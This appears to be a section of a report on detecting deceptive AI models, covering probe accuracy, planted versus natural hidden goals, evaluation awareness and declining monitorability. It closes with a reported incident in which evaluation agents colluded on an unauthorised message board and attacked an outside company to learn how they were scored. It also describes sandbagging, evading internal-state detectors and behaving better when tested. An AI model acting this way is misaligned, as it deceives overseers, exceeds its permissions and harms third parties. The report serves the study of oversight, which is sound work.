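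The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used the internal states of a different model that had processed a record of the agent's actions. It could therefore have learned what deceptive transcripts look like, but it had no access to the deceiver's own internal states.

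| Probe and test | Deceptive cases caught | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as published | 96% or more | 1% | 96 or more |
| The same, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 73 |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 28 |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 19 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business customers | 94% | 2% | 47 |
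| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free customers | 2% | 2% | 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured false alarms on different kinds of honest behaviour. Together, the results still suggest that a deceptive model often differs internally from an honest one, even when its answers look normal. The last row is the exception, because the difference may not exist during the audit.

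### Planted goals and natural ones

A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly to do one strange thing alters a small and fairly readable part of its internal states. A goal that developed gradually might leave a more diffuse trace. Taylor and colleagues warn that a single example may restore the abilities of a model with a planted password but fail with a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

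Deception that a model develops on its own may be harder to find than deception trained into it, but it might also leave more written evidence. The sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform and did not have to reason about it, so reading their notes could not have exposed them. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might work out the plan in writing, at least while models still need written reasoning for difficult tasks. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The uncertainty is considerable, since a change in training methods alone more than halved the auditor's success rate in *AuditBench*.

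Researchers also have to show that a planted lie is a lie, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers' examples can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed. Studies of corporate fraud have the same weakness.

One experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to a natural case. It tested models developed in China, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions without having been trained to do so for an experiment. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the researchers used only answers that another AI model had judged clearly false or clearly truthful. The models' developers may also have wanted the false answers, in which case the behaviour does not reflect a goal hidden from them.

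Most of these experiments also don't test models that have adapted to the detector. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training can make a model evade detectors that examine its internal states. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant behaviour in certain kinds of model and no computationally feasible test would detect it.

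### Models in use or close to it

Auditors of real models face all these problems without knowing whether there is anything to find. They also have to consider whether the model recognises the audit. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI that tracked evaluation awareness during training. In one training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true figure may have been higher, because the researchers could count only awareness that the model expressed. They also found evidence that models behaved better when they recognised a test, which bears on the first step, whether an incongruity exists at all.

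Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Monitorability here means how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and when it gave the model a reason to evade the monitor.

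OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its monitors, though the evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told them to try. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Some outside experts worry more about future models, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They fear that other companies will copy and extend a feature of Astra's design until models reason in ways that people cannot read at all. Auditors would then lose one way to detect incongruities.

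OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time when run without the safeguards it has in public use, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves differently in that test. But Astra's written reasoning also became less informative, which makes it harder to know whether the model learned to respect limits or to recognise the test.

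OpenAI designed that test after a real incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

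Anyone who had read the message board would have had an enormous amount of evidence, but nobody read it in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own report, the company established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Because these agents had left a very large written record of what they were doing, the case does not show how long a careful deception would have lasted. Hollinsworth and colleagues say nobody can be sure why developers were not already using AI monitors on agents like these, but they suspect cost was one reason.
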